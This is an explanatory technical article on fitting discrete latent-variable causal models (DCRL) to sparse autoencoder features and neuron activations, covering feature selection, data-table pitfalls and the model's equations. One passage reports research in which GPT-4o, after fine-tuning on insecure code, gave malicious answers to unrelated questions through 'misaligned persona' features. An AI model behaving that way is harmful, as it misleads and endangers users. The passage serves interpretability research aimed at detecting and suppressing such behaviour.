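# Discrete latent variables in neural network activations: fitting them to features and testing them by intervention

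## Background: features, latent variables and interventions

A neural network processes an input by computing a long list of numbers at each layer. Researchers often break these numbers down into features, units that respond to something fairly specific in the input, such as a language, a weekday or a polite turn of phrase. One sentence can switch on dozens of features at once, and some groups of features often switch on together. A single underlying state may explain such a group, as one illness can explain a fever, a cough and a sore throat. Discrete causal representation learning is a statistical method for finding such states. It assumes there are a few unobserved variables, each either on or off, and infers from the data which features each variable affects and how the variables affect one another.

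Features firing together does not by itself show that such a state exists. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that features can fire together because they jointly represent one thing or because two concepts tend to appear in the same texts. A feature for referees and a feature for goalkeepers would both fire on match reports even if the network handled the two separately. Features that fire on nearly everything also fire alongside nearly every other feature. Features that divide one concept among themselves, such as one for each day of the week, rarely fire together, so a strong tendency to exclude each other can also be a sign of a shared concept.

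### Activations and features

An activation $h$ is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position. In a language model, each position holds a token (a word or part of a word), so a text of 200 tokens produces 200 activations at every layer. The simplest feature is a single entry of $h$, or one neuron. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to use directions as features. A direction is a fixed pattern spread across many entries of $h$.

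The usual tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. An ordinary autoencoder passes its input through a code shorter than the input and then tries to rebuild the input from that code, which forces it to compress. An SAE works differently, as *Position* (2025), an argument for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, explains: its code may be longer than the input, but only a few entries of the code can differ from zero at any one time. In a common form, the encoder computes the code $x$ from the activation,

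$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}),$$

where $W$ is a table of weights, $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a constant vector, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions,

$$\hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} x_j\, d_j .$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, and $x_j$ is how strongly the feature fires on this input. If $x_{12}=3$, $x_{907}=0.5$ and every other entry is zero, the rebuilt activation is the constant $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ plus three times direction 12 plus half of direction 907.

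Training adjusts the weights and directions while the language model itself stays fixed. A standard objective, which *Latent Terms* (2026) gives in its background section, is to make

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$$

as small as possible. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of all the features and so pushes most of them to zero, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error is worth accepting for a sparser code. Some SAEs drop the second term and simply cap the number of features that may fire.

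This objective does not specify which features belong together, and its penalty treats each feature separately, so any grouping has to come from further analysis of the codes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) counts a feature as active when its entry in the code is above zero, and treats the set of active features as the signature of an activation. In the small example above, the signature is {12, 907}. The analysis then looks for structure that explains the signatures collected from a few thousand texts.

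In statistics, a latent variable is one that nobody can observe directly. Many papers, including *Beyond a Bag of Features*, call SAE units "latents", even though anyone who has the network and the SAE can compute their values exactly.

### Latent variables and causal graphs

A latent variable is an unobserved variable that someone posits to explain a pattern across several observed ones. For example, a doctor sees a patient's symptoms and infers the disease. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026), which introduced the method of that name (DCRL), notes that probabilistic models in medicine often represent diseases as discrete latent variables that generate symptoms and test results.

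Suppose that 10% of the patients in a clinic have flu. Of those with flu, 80% have a fever and 70% have a cough. Of those without flu, 5% have a fever and 10% have a cough. Within each group, fever and cough are independent. Over the whole clinic, 12.5% of patients then have a fever and 16% have a cough. If the two symptoms were also independent over the whole clinic, 2% of patients would have both, but about 6% do. Flu accounts for all of the excess, which disappears if we look only at the patients with flu or only at those without it.

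Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them gives no further information about the other. This property lets a few latent variables account for many correlations. If hundreds of features were conditionally independent given a small number of on/off states, those states would compactly explain why the features occur together.

A causal graph is a drawing of such an account. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The graphs in question contain no cycles: following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The flu example has an arrow from flu to fever and one from flu to cough, and none between fever and cough. From the arrows one can write down how the joint probability breaks into pieces, one for each variable given the variables that point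 to it:

$$P(\text{flu},\text{fever},\text{cough})=P(\text{flu})\,P(\text{fever}\mid\text{flu})\,P(\text{cough}\mid\text{flu}).$$

The missing arrow between fever and cough means that they are independent given flu. A graph with several diseases would also have arrows between the diseases, since one illness can make another more likely. DCRL uses arrows both from latent variables to features and between latent variables.

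### Observing a value and setting it

The graph is causal, rather than a compact summary of correlations, because it also predicts what happens when someone changes one of the variables. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) illustrates the difference with two examples. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. Similarly, the number of storks predicts birth rates in Europe fairly well, but importing storks would not raise the birth rate.

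The standard notation for setting a value from outside is $do(\cdot)$. In the clinic, $P(\text{cough}\mid\text{fever})$ is 48%, because patients with a fever are likely to have flu. If somebody instead raised patients' temperatures artificially, whether or not they had flu, the chance of a cough, $P(\text{cough}\mid do(\text{fever}))$, would stay at 16%, the figure for the clinic as a whole. Under $do(\text{flu}=1)$, the chance of a fever rises to 80% and the chance of a cough to 70%, because flu causes both.

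Someone looking for a latent variable does not have the column that records who has flu. The remaining table of fevers and coughs fits the flu graph perfectly, but it fits equally well a graph with no hidden disease, in which fever directly causes coughing, so that 48% of feverish patients cough and 11% of the others do. More data on these two symptoms could not distinguish the two graphs. A drug that abolished fever could, because it would reduce coughing to 11% if fever causes coughing but leave it at 16% if flu causes both. One way to choose between the graphs is therefore to give the drug and measure how many patients cough. The other is to observe more symptoms and assume more about how they arise until only one graph fits, at which point the latent structure is said to be identifiable.

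Intervention is unusually practical in a neural network because a researcher can change an activation in the middle of a run and let the computation continue. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) uses $do(\cdot)$ only for changing the model's internal state, not for selecting inputs on which a certain activation occurred. The simplest such change is steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction $d_j$ to the activation $h$.

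The distinction matters in practice because, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) observe in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, researchers usually find features by ranking how strongly their firing is associated with a behaviour, then steer or delete the features they find. In one example, the language model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature ranked first for association hardly changed that probability, while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo, Li and Chen picked the example after the fact, so it shows that a feature's association with a behaviour can differ from its effect on that behaviour, but not how often this happens.

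### Causal representation learning

Most methods for inferring causal graphs assume that the variables are given. An epidemiologist, for example, starts with columns for smoking, age and cancer, and asks which affects which. A photograph has only pixels, and it seldom makes sense to ask whether one pixel causes another. In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues identified finding the variables as a central problem for AI and causality. They called it causal representation learning (CRL), "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations".

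Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, describe causal representation learning as a combination of three older lines of work: latent variable models, causal graphs and deep learning. In one of their examples, from genetics, the expression of a set of genes rises and falls together. A biologist may do better to treat the whole set as one causal variable, a gene programme, than to draw causal arrows among thousands of individual genes. A group of network features that fire together could likewise be treated as one variable.

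Many different short codes can reconstruct the data or predict equally well, yet intervening on their variables can have different effects. Suppose a code has two on/off variables, $A$ and $B$, and we replace $B$ with a variable $C$ that is on exactly when $A$ and $B$ differ. The pair $(A, C)$ carries the same information as $(A, B)$, because $A$ and $C$ determine $B$, so both codes give the same predictions. But switching $A$ while holding $C$ fixed also flips $B$, so an intervention on the first variable is a different intervention in each code. Moran and Aragam make the general point that two generative models can match the same data exactly while their internal workings are completely different, and that a model can produce realistic samples without capturing the underlying process.

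CRL therefore has to add something to the goal of preserving information. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, divide any representation learning method into a task, which specifies what information the code must keep, and a constraint, which specifies what structure the code must have. In this scheme, the sparsity of an SAE is a generic constraint because it gives the code a simple structure without tying it to a causal model. A CRL method takes its constraint from a causal model, for instance that the variables follow a graph with few arrows, so its result can only be as good as that model.

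In *Understanding Language Models 1*, a blog post comparing the two fields, Song (2026) pairs each SAE feature with a causal variable, so that a circuit (a small part of the network that accounts for some behaviour) becomes a causal graph over features. Applying DCRL to a network would instead treat the features as symptoms and the causal variables as unobserved states behind them. This is a stronger hypothesis, and it leaves open where such a state would be. For example, the variable that best explains the referee and goalkeeper features may be "this text is about football", which is a fact about the text and not necessarily something the network computes and uses.

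Restricting the variables to on/off values is also a substantive choice. Zhang and colleagues defend it because in many settings the aim is to infer a state that supports a decision, such as whether a patient has a disease or a pupil has mastered a skill. They add that dividing a continuous scale into such states afterwards requires arbitrary thresholds. The case for on/off variables is less clear in a neural network. Bhalla and colleagues found concepts such as temperature and the year laid out along smooth curves in a language model's activations, which a single on/off variable can describe only crudely.

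### The procedure in outline

Applied to a network, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Select features. An SAE offers many thousands, so the researcher picks a set that bears on the question at hand.
2. Build the data table. Each row is one text or one position in a text, each column is one feature, and each entry records how strongly the feature fired or just whether it did.
3. Posit discrete latent variables. The researcher decides how many there are and assumes two sets of arrows: a measurement graph, which links each latent variable to its child features, and a latent graph, which links the latent variables to one another.
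4. Fit the model. DCRL first estimates the measurement graph and how often each combination of latent states occurs. It then draws an artificial sample of latent states from that estimate, and searches for the latent graph that best accounts for the sample.
5. Check the result against data that played no part in the fit, and against simpler explanations of the same coincidences.
6. Intervene. The researcher changes activations in a way meant to correspond to $do(Z=1)$ for some latent variable $Z$, and compares what follows with the model's prediction.

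Zhang and colleagues contributed steps 3 and 4. They tested them on simulations, the times that American eighth-graders took over mathematics questions, and computer-generated pictures of balls on a seesaw, but not on network activations. Their proofs concern data generated by a model of the form they assume. Nobody designed the features of a language model to meet those assumptions, so experiments are needed to find out whether they come close enough.

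## Choosing the features and turning them into data

An SAE usually has far more features than a model with a few latent variables can sensibly describe. One that OpenAI trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o has two million. In a table of 3,000 texts, a feature that fires on one text in a thousand fires about three times. Even if half of those firings coincided with another feature's, the two would fire together on only one or two texts, too few to distinguish a pattern from chance. Two million features also form about two trillion pairs, so some are certain to coincide by chance. A hundred features that each fire on a tenth of the texts form only 4,950 pairs, and by chance alone each pair would fire together on about 30 texts, enough to compare with the actual count.

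The number of latent states grows as well. With $K$ on/off variables there are $2^K$ combinations, about a thousand for ten variables and more than a billion for thirty. A whole dictionary covers everything the texts can be about, so it would need many variables. Zhang and colleagues mention a procedure for estimating $K$ only as a possible extension. Researchers therefore do better to pick tens or hundreds of features that bear on one question. How they pick these features partly determines which latent variables they can find.

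### Selecting features that changed

One way to choose features is to run the same prompts through two versions of a model and keep the features whose average strength differs most. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, la Tour and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of insecure code examples. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They found several SAE features that correspond to "misaligned personas", including a toxic one that controls this behavior most strongly.

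A follow-up from December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, took the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice and steered the misaligned models with each in turn. Several restored good behaviour. The feature whose activity fell most worked best, bringing both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. Further down the list, the size of the fall was a poor predictor of how well steering worked. The ten most effective features included those ranked 505th, 860th and 950th, and testing only the top 100 would have found just three of the ten.

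The same method can compare two sets of prompts, or several stages of training. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a small language model through reinforcement learning (training by reward) on mathematics problems. They computed each feature's drift,

$$\Delta_j=\bar x_j(\text{after})-\bar x_j(\text{before}),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average strength over the examples. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic operators, the delimiters around formulas, and the breaks between steps, while features for the entities and units in the problems weakened. When Du and colleagues steered the original model with the strengthened features, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%. The share that were correct regardless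 of format changed much less. The ranking had found a real change, but someone who wanted to study mathematical reasoning would have ended up with a table of formatting features.

Ranking by average change also misses features that fire as often as before but alongside different features, and it favours features with large numerical values. A more serious problem arises if the researcher then puts rows from both conditions into one table. Suppose two features are independent within each model, and each fires on 10% of texts before fine-tuning and 60% after. In an equal mixture, each fires on 35% of rows. If they were independent in the mixture, they would fire together on about 12% of rows, but they do so on 18.5%. A latent variable that only records which model produced the row fully explains the excess. Fitting the model to one condition at a time avoids this.

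### Selecting features that affect an output

A researcher who cares about one particular output can instead select the features that influence it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, start from a pair of texts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number $m$ computed from the model's output, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of feature $j$ is the change in $m$ on the first text $t$ when they set the feature to the strength $x'_j$ it has on the second:

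$$\mathrm{IE}_j=m\big(t\mid do(x_j=x'_j)\big)-m(t).$$

Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so they estimate the effect from the slope of $m$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_j=\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_j}\,(x'_j-x_j).$$

Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for all features at once. The estimate is generally accurate but too low in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues instead used slopes at ten points between the two values. They then kept every feature whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. When the texts had no common template, they summed each feature's effects over all positions in a text before applying the threshold.

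In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, fewer than 100 units accounted for most of the performance on four kinds of subject–verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the SAE, because some of those units are the SAE's reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector but counts as one unit.

The resulting list depends entirely on $m$. It omits features that matter a great deal to the model but don't affect the choice between "is" and "are". It also omits pairs of features that can substitute for each other, since changing either alone has little effect. A circuit runs through several layers, and its earlier features directly cause its later ones, but DCRL allows no arrows between features. DCRL could therefore incorrectly infer a hidden state behind two features when one directly influences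 the other. Taking all the features from one layer removes most of this risk.

### Selecting features by a statistical test

*Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) uses a randomised trial to select features. In its ecological application, experimenters treat some ants with a substance and film both treated and untreated ants. A vision model turns the films into activations, and an SAE turns the activations into features. A $t$-test then checks whether each feature's average differs between the two groups. If the inputs were prompts, the treatment could be a sentence added to a random half of them.

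Testing thousands of features at the usual 5% level would produce hundreds of false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 10,000 features is tested at the 0.0005% level. This guards against flagging features that do not respond to the treatment at all, but not features that respond very slightly. SAE features leak, meaning that a feature that mainly tracks something else may still shift a little with the outcome. The signal in a $t$-test grows with the square root of the number of rows, while the corrected cutoff depends only on the number of tests. Mencattini and colleagues prove that with enough data the test flags every leaking feature.

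Suppose the treatment shifts the real outcome by one standard deviation and a leaking feature by a hundredth of that. With 10,000 tests and two equal groups, the leaking feature has an even chance of being flagged at about 830,000 rows. A dataset of 4,000 texts with 200 tokens each has nearly that many, 800,000, if each token counts as a row.

To fix this, they take the significant feature with the largest effect, test all the others again while holding it fixed, and repeat until nothing significant remains. This gives a short list with roughly one feature for each separate effect, which suits an ecologist but not someone fitting DCRL. A latent variable shows up as several features that vary together, and this procedure discards all but one of them. The uncorrected list includes too much, because some of its features have only a trace of the effect. One compromise is to use the short list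 to identify the effects, then add back the features that respond strongly to each.

With any selection method, the features that score highest in a sample do so partly by chance. Selecting features on one half of the texts and fitting the model to the other half keeps those chance effects from carrying over into the fit.

### Building the table

After choosing the columns, the researcher has to decide whether each row is a token, a prompt or a whole conversation. Du and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from the last token of each prompt, which gives one row per prompt without combining positions. If a row instead covers many tokens, each entry has to summarise a feature's strengths across them. For a feature with strengths 0, 0, 2, 0 and 3 over five tokens, the entry could be 1 (it fired), 2 (the number of firings), 3 (the maximum) or 1 (the average).

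Pooling of this kind can create dependence between features. If two features fire independently, each on 1% of tokens, then each appears at least once in 18% of 20-token texts and 87% of 200-token texts. In a table with equal numbers of 20-token and 200-token texts, the two features appear together in 39% of rows, although independence would predict 27%. A latent variable fitted to this table would represent text length. Cutting all texts to the same length, or recording the share of tokens on which each feature fires, removes most of the effect.

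On/off entries also need a threshold, because counting everything above zero treats a faint response like a strong one. Du and colleagues count only strengths above 0.5 when they look at the tokens on which a feature fires strongly. The right cutoff depends on the scale of the SAE, and there is little reason to trust a latent variable that appears at one threshold but disappears at a slightly different one.

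Keeping the activation strengths avoids a threshold but leaves many exact zeros. A feature that fires on 2% of tokens is zero in 98% of rows and takes a range of positive values in the rest, so no bell curve fits it. A suitable model describes whether the feature fires separately from how strongly it fires.

The SAE that Du and colleagues used caps the number of features that may fire, so a feature can be zero only because others were stronger. In a toy dictionary of four equally common features where exactly two fire in each row, each pair fires together in one row in six, compared with one in four if the features were independent and fired at the same rates. This difference shrinks when the dictionary is large and every feature is rare, but it can matter among features that fire often.

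If rows are tokens, neighbouring rows are far from independent. A feature for French stays on through a French paragraph, so 200 rows from that paragraph say little more about how common French is than one row would. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent rows is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(L-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of rows, $L$ the number of tokens in each text, and $\rho$ the correlation between two rows of the same text. With 800,000 rows, 200 tokens per text and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about 38,000. Ignoring it makes chance overlaps look like firm evidence: in a collection of twenty long documents, two of which happen to be both French and legal, the French and legal features fire together on thousands of rows. Error estimates should therefore come from resampling whole texts. For the same reason, a test set should consist of texts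 the fit has not used, since held-out tokens from familiar texts are too easy to predict.

### Leaving out rows

Leaving out columns does not change the relationships among the remaining features, but leaving out rows can if the choice of rows depends on the features. Suppose two features fire independently, each half the time, and the researcher, wanting only relevant texts, keeps the rows where at least one fires.

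| First feature | Second feature | Share of all rows | Share of kept rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| on | off | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| off | on | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| off | off | 1/4 | none |

Among the kept rows, the second feature fires half the time when the first fires and every time when the first does not. The two features are independent in the full table, so the dependence comes entirely from the filter. A latent variable that makes one feature more likely and the other less likely would still help explain that dependence.

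This is easy to do by accident. Deleting rows in which no selected feature fires saves memory but has this effect. Collecting the texts on which a feature fires most strongly has it too, as does keeping only conversations in which the model refused a request, if several features contribute to refusal. It is safer to choose texts by a rule fixed in advance that does not depend on the features or on what they influence, and to keep the rows that are all zeros. If the question is specifically about refusals, the latent variables describe how features occur together among refusals and may not carry over to other conversations.

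### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

Other false patterns come from the SAE's dictionary. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. A feature for cities might become separate features for Paris, Tokyo and Lagos. These rarely fire on the same token, but they fire together when each row of the table is a whole travel article. The choice of row can therefore affect whether the pieces of one concept seem positively or negatively correlated.

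Absorption can make two features look mutually exclusive in the table even though one concept includes the other. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for animals and a specific one for dogs. The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature represents a dog than when two do, so training can build the animal direction into the dog feature and leave the animal feature off for dogs. If 20% of tokens name an animal and a quarter of those name a dog, the animal feature fires only on the 15% of tokens that name other animals, and never alongside the dog feature.

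SAE training also starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. Part of the difference is only in the numbering. Du and colleagues note that separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so feature 907 in one is unrelated to feature 907 in the other. They avoid this problem by training a single SAE on activations from every stage of training. Matching features by direction can align the numbering between two SAEs, but some features may have no close counterpart. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay survey, reports that teams mapping the same model got different results, but this is weak evidence about random seeds because the teams may have differed in many other ways.

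Near-duplicate features are the most direct cause of false latent variables. Suppose two features both respond to semicolons. Each fires on 10% of rows, and they fire together on 9%, nine times as often as chance would predict. A latent variable that is on in 10% of rows fits these figures almost exactly if each feature fires in 95% of the rows where the variable is on and in about 0.5% of the others. This variable is one semicolon detector counted twice, though it looks like a well-supported hidden state. If the researcher has allowed for only five latent variables, it also uses up one of them.

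Duplicates usually have similar directions $d_j$ and fire most strongly on the same tokens, so a researcher can find most of them before fitting and keep one from each group. Features with a real common cause also fire together, so no filter can separate them cleanly from duplicates, and a strict one will remove some that aren't duplicates. Repeating the whole analysis on an SAE trained with a different seed is a good further check. If the latent variable disappears, it was probably an artifact of the first SAE's dictionary.

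### Neurons or SAE features

One way to avoid the dictionary's faults is to use the network's own neurons as columns instead. The standard objection is that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in an essay published on 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats the strongly positive and strongly negative sides of a neuron's range as separate poles. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

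He attributes this to neurons coming to detect related things during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He also argues that a famous neuron in an early image model, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, detects a V shape. He calls the language-model figures preliminary and says they depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing.

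Other researchers found the essay interesting but had reservations. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, did not think it changed the big picture much and found its definition of a single meaning too loose. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he adds that explaining some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete account. An earlier project of Cammarata's had judged only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and the newsletter thezvi objects that this figure is not comparable with the new 90%. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons are interpretable. That is still a large rise, though better tools and a different standard may both have contributed.

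Goodfire's technical companion, co-written by Cammarata, appeared on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) groups a neuron's firings by their role in the network's computation rather than by whether the texts look alike. By that standard, most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one role or one dominant role, although some "are genuinely polysemantic", meaning that they have unrelated roles. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

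*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the model's output. It reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron promotes the word "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so it has one function if judged by its output but two if judged by its inputs. *NeuronScope* (2026), which clusters the texts that activate a neuron, reports about five clusters per neuron at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

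The data table depends on which inputs activate a neuron. A 1 in the "John" neuron's column can mean that the text is about passwords or about the Bible. The neuron may still be usable, because the measurement graph can give a feature arrows from two latent variables, but this makes the graph denser and harder to infer. Neurons also have advantages over SAE features, because they do not change with an SAE's random seed and they leave no reconstruction error. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, that error was 1–15% of the variation in the activations.

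Neurons also need more preparation than SAE features. In current language models they are seldom exactly zero, so each neuron needs a threshold to produce on/off entries. Tigges and colleagues found most of a neuron's influence above the 97th percentile of its range and below the 3rd, which suggests using two columns per neuron, one for each extreme. The two columns can never both be on at the same token, which creates another dependence that isn't caused by a hidden state. If the result of Marks and colleagues carries over from their very small model, a behaviour that takes fewer than a hundred SAE features may take more than a thousand neurons, too many for a table of a few thousand texts. SAE features are therefore the more practical starting point for a small table, and the fit can be repeated on neurons from the same layer as a second set of columns.

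## The model: binary latent variables and two graphs

DCRL is a generative model of a table of features. For each row, it first draws a value, on or off, for every latent variable, and then uses those values to draw an entry for every feature. Fitting the model means inferring latent variables that could have produced a given table.

In a small invented example, each row is one text. The latent variable $Z_1$ is on for legal texts, and $Z_2$ is on for texts that state an obligation. Six features respond to these two variables.

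### The latent variables and their graph

In general there are $K$ latent variables, $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$, each equal to 0 or 1. A full set of values $z=(z_1,\dots,z_K)$ is a state, and each of the $2^K$ states has a probability. The latent graph breaks this probability into one piece per variable:

$$P(Z=z)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(Z_k=z_k\mid Z_{\mathrm{pa}(k)}=z_{\mathrm{pa}(k)}\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(k)$ stands for the parents of $Z_k$, the latent variables with an arrow to it. With few arrows in the graph, far fewer numbers are needed to specify the joint distribution. Ten binary variables have 1,024 joint states, so an unrestricted list of their probabilities takes 1,023 numbers (the last one follows because they add up to one). If the ten variables form a chain, each pointing to the next, 19 numbers are enough, one for the first variable and two for each of the others.

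In the example, the graph has a single arrow from $Z_1$ to $Z_2$. Legal texts make up 40% of all texts. An obligation appears in 80% of the legal texts and 20% of the others.

| Legal text ($Z_1$) | Obligation ($Z_2$) | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.32 |

An arrow from $Z_2$ to $Z_1$ could produce the same four probabilities, so we cannot infer the arrow's direction from them. We also need interventions to find out what such an arrow could mean inside a network.

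### From latent variables to features

The measurement graph $Q$ is a table with one row per feature and one column per latent variable. The entry $q_{j,k}$ is 1 if $Z_k$ directly affects feature $j$, and 0 otherwise. In the example, features 1, 3 and 5 are the child features of $Z_1$, and features 2, 4 and 6 are those of $Z_2$:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&0\\0&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each feature has a score, which is a starting value plus a contribution from every parent that is on:

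$$\eta_j(z)=\beta_{j,0}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_{j,k}\,\beta_{j,k}\,z_k.$$

The score then sets the probability distribution of the feature's entry. For on/off entries, Zhang and colleagues use a Bernoulli distribution (a weighted coin toss) and turn the score into a probability with the logistic function:

$$P(X_j=1\mid Z=z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta_j(z)}}.$$

Every feature in the example fires with probability 0.9 when its parent is on and 0.1 when it is off. These probabilities correspond to scores of 2.2 and −2.2, so each feature has a starting value of −2.2 and a coefficient of 4.4.

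Other kinds of entry need other distributions. If an entry counts how often a feature fired in a text, the usual choice is a Poisson distribution, commonly with mean $e^{\eta_j(z)}$. For a continuous measurement, the model can use a Gaussian centred on $\eta_j(z)$, with a separate spread $\gamma_j$ for each feature. One table can contain all three kinds of entry.

SAE strengths are harder to model because many are exactly zero and DCRL gives each feature only one score. That score would have to determine both the chance that the feature fires and its typical strength, by a rule the researcher fixes in advance.

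The last assumption is that, once the latent state is known, the features are independent of one another. The probability of a whole row $x$ is then a sum over all the states that could lie behind it:

$$P(X=x)=\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}^K}P(Z=z)\prod_{j=1}^{J}P(X_j=x_j\mid Z=z),$$

where $J$ is the number of features.

In the example, feature 1 fires in 42% of rows ($0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.1$), and so does feature 3. If they were independent, they would fire together in about 18% of rows. They actually do so in

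$$0.4\times0.9^2+0.6\times0.1^2=0.33,$$

or 33%. Features 1 and 2 have different parents, yet they too fire together more often than chance predicts, in 28% of rows instead of 19%. That excess comes entirely from the arrow between $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and it is how the latent graph leaves a trace in the table.

Suppose features 1, 3 and 5 fire on a text and the other three do not. By Bayes' rule, the same numbers give a 98.6% probability that the text is legal and states no obligation, even though only 8% of all texts are of that kind.

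### Interactions and ordered levels

So far the contributions of a feature's parents simply add up. In the general version, a combination of parents can also have an effect of its own. If $K_j$ is the set of parents of feature $j$, the score becomes

$$\eta_j(z)=\sum_{S\subseteq K_j}\beta_{j,S}\prod_{k\in S}z_k.$$

For a feature with two parents, the score is $\beta_0+\beta_1z_1+\beta_2z_2+\beta_{12}z_1z_2$, where the last term contributes only when both parents are on. Suppose a seventh feature, which responds to the word "shall", fires in 10% of texts when both latent variables are off, in 20% when exactly one is on, and in 90% when both are. Each variable alone adds 0.81 to the score. Together, these two contributions would raise the probability to only 36%, so the interaction coefficient $\beta_{12}$ must be 2.77 to bring it to 90%.

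A feature with five parents can have 32 coefficients in the general version and six in the additive one. Zhang and colleagues prove their main identifiability theorem for the general version but fit the additive one. Their definition also requires each parent to have some effect alone. This rules out a feature that responds to legal obligations but not at all to legal texts or obligations separately, although the definition allows those separate effects to be very small.

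Latent variables can also have more than two levels, as long as the levels have an order. If $Z_k$ takes the values $0,1,\dots,M_k-1$, each level it reaches adds its own contribution. Without interactions, the score is

$$\eta_j(z)=\beta_{j,0}+\sum_{k\in K_j}\sum_{v=1}^{M_k-1}\beta_{j,k,v}\,\mathbf 1[z_k\ge v],$$

where $\mathbf 1[z_k\ge v]$ is 1 if $Z_k$ has reached level $v$ and 0 otherwise. The obligation variable could have the levels "none", "recommended" and "required". If a feature fires in 10%, 30% and 90% of texts at these levels, the first step adds 1.35 to the score and the second adds 3.04. The steps need not be equal, so the model does not treat the levels as evenly spaced. The price is a larger number of states: ten variables with three levels each have 59,049.

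### Latent classes, codebooks and hierarchies

A simpler model, called a latent class model, would use a single latent variable with many unordered values. Each text belongs to one class, and the features are independent within each class. DCRL is a latent class model with $2^K$ classes and extra structure. Without that structure, the four states in the example would become four unrelated classes, and the model would not represent that two of them are both legal. Each class would have its own firing rate for each of the six features, so the model would take 27 numbers, compared with 15 for DCRL. With ten binary latent variables and 100 features, the latent class model takes 102,400 firing rates, while additive DCRL with two parents per feature takes 300 coefficients.

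A learned codebook has a similar limitation. It is a list of vectors learned from activations, and each activation is replaced with the nearest vector on the list. A codebook with four entries might pick out the four states of the example, but the entry numbers would not show which entries have "legal" in common. Using several codebooks, each for a different part of the activation, comes closer to a set of separate variables. Each activation still gets one definite code from each codebook, whereas DCRL gives a probability for every state.

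Discrete concepts can form a hierarchy. If "dog" falls under "animal", every text about a dog is also about an animal. The arrows in DCRL are less strict. In the example, obligations are more common in legal texts, but 12% of all texts state an obligation without being legal. Zhang and colleagues' proofs don't cover strict hierarchies, because they require every state to have a positive probability, including "dog but not animal". In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) object that hierarchies may miss other relationships among concepts in text. Their model of text, like DCRL, allows any acyclic graph.

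### Discrete or continuous variables

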